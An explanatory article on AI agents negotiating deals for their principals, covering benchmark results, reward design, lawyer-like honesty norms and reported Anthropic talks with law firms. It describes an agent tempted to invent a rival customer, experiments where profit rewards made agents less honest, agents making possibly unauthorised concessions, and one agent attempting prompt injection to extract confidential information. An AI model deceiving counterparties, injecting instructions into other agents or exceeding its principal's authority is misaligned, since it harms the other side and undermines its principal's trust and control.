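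All four contracts are valid because AgenticPay requires only that neither side loses. An agent that always agreed to a contract like the second would have a perfect agreement rate, even though it wasted a third of the possible gain and left the buyer with almost nothing. Efficiency also doesn't measure how evenly the gain is split, and the buyer is much better off with the inefficient contract at $80 than with the efficient one at $129.

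The five models in the study, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, often reached agreements but did poorly on the benchmark's overall measure, GlobalScore. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest score, at 42.3 out of 100. The score also reflects speed and gives extra weight to the most valuable agreements, so it is not the percentage of the possible gain that a model achieved. Scores fell by 5.7 points on average when the task grew from one buyer and one seller to markets with several, and by as much as 11.5 points for models whose weights are public.

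The agents wrote private notes about what the other side might want before each message, but they often failed to discover its preferences or to trade a term they valued little for one they valued more. Liu, Gu and colleagues conclude that fluent conversation does not amount to economic reasoning. These failures can matter more to a principal than a few dollars on the price. More loyal agents would not fix them, since both the buyer and the seller lose.

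### What to reward in an agent with a client

Suppose the phone seller's agent has three ways to close a deal with express delivery. It could invent a rival customer and get $129, a gain of $59 for its principal. It could bargain hard but honestly and get $115, a gain of $45. Or it could offer the even split at $100, a gain of $30. If the agent is rewarded only for its principal's gain, its best choice is to lie. If the reward also includes a large enough penalty for deception, its best choice is to bargain hard but honestly. If the reward is instead the product of the buyer's and seller's gains, its best choice is the even split.

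**Full loyalty to the principal.** A person who hands over a negotiation usually can't watch it, so she needs to know whose side the agent is on. If it may weigh other people's interests, she can't tell how much of her money it will give away. The other side can look after itself or send its own agent. The agent also isn't a good judge of who needs a concession. In Project Swap, agents predicted their own principals' tastes only somewhat better than chance, and they presumably knew less about everyone else's. Human agents have similar duties. Colliander reports that Anthropic's researchers drew a comparison with American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price for their clients.

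This argument is strongest when both sides are equally well represented. In Project Deal, one side was often represented less well and had trouble noticing. Rewarding an agent only for its principal's gain also means rewarding it for profit, which made bargaining agents less honest in experiments by Miceli-Barone and colleagues.

Lawyers are the usual model for an agent that is loyal to its client but bound by rules of honest conduct. A lawyer doesn't have to care how much the other side gains, but may not use every means to reduce it. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid a lawyer from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to the other side. Such limits benefit clients too, because when the other side can believe what an agent says, the two sides can reach deals faster and find terms that suit both. Most people both buy and sell, so they lose from other people's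 lies what they gain from their own agent's lies.

The rule has to specify what counts as a lie. Under the official comment on the model rule, a statement about what settlement a client would accept is ordinarily not a statement of material fact. A lawyer could probably say that his client won't accept less than $2.30 when she would, but could not invent a rival bid. A developer who wanted agents to be more honest than lawyers would have to penalise both. Requiring honesty would do little for people with weaker agents. The Opus agent that got $65 for the bike did not need to lie to get $27 more than Haiku did. A rule against exploiting the other side's ignorance or weakness might help these people, but it would be much harder to write and enforce.

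The best argument for training agents to care about both sides is that one developer's model may act for everyone in a market, as Claude did in both experiments. If the developer trains it to take a dollar more from the other side, one customer gains what another loses, so its customers as a group are no better off. The developer could help them more by training agents to find deals that both sides prefer, such as the one with express delivery. This would also give people with weaker agents some protection, even if they don't notice when a deal is bad.

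The comparison with lawyers fails here because a law firm is normally not allowed to represent both sides of a negotiation. An agent that gives equal weight to both sides' interests is closer to a mediator, whom both sides choose knowing he is neutral. Someone who believes she has hired a representative but gets a mediator has been misled, even if the deal is fair. Her agent may also lose out to selfish agents, as the cooperators did in Trust-and-Split.

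Loyalty within rules of honest conduct seems the best default of the three. The principal knows whose side her agent is on, and strangers have a reason to believe what it says. She can still be generous by telling the agent to split the difference with a neighbour, or to take a worse book so that someone else gets one. The main drawback is that skilled agents will still get better deals than weak ones.

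### The reported talks with law firms

Anthropic may be asking law firms how lawyers represent their clients while respecting fair outcomes. The Financial Times reported this on October 18, 2026, in *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals*. According to NDTV Profit's summary, the report relied on two people familiar with the company's thinking. The newspaper did not name them, and Anthropic declined to comment, so the report remains unconfirmed.

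The work reportedly concerns "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests, including how far an agent should trust another agent without becoming paranoid. Some suspicion is necessary. In one of Vaccaro's negotiations, an agent tried to extract confidential information from its counterpart through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a message in the hope that the other model will obey them.

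Anthropic has also reportedly considered a signed document that would confirm the agent's task and rules. Colliander compares this to a power of attorney. It could state whether the principal would accept less so that others get something, which would have settled whether the concessions in Project Swap were authorised. But it could not list everything an agent might need to know, such as which snowboard its principal already owns. This is one reason the company is reportedly also considering how often an agent should stop and ask.
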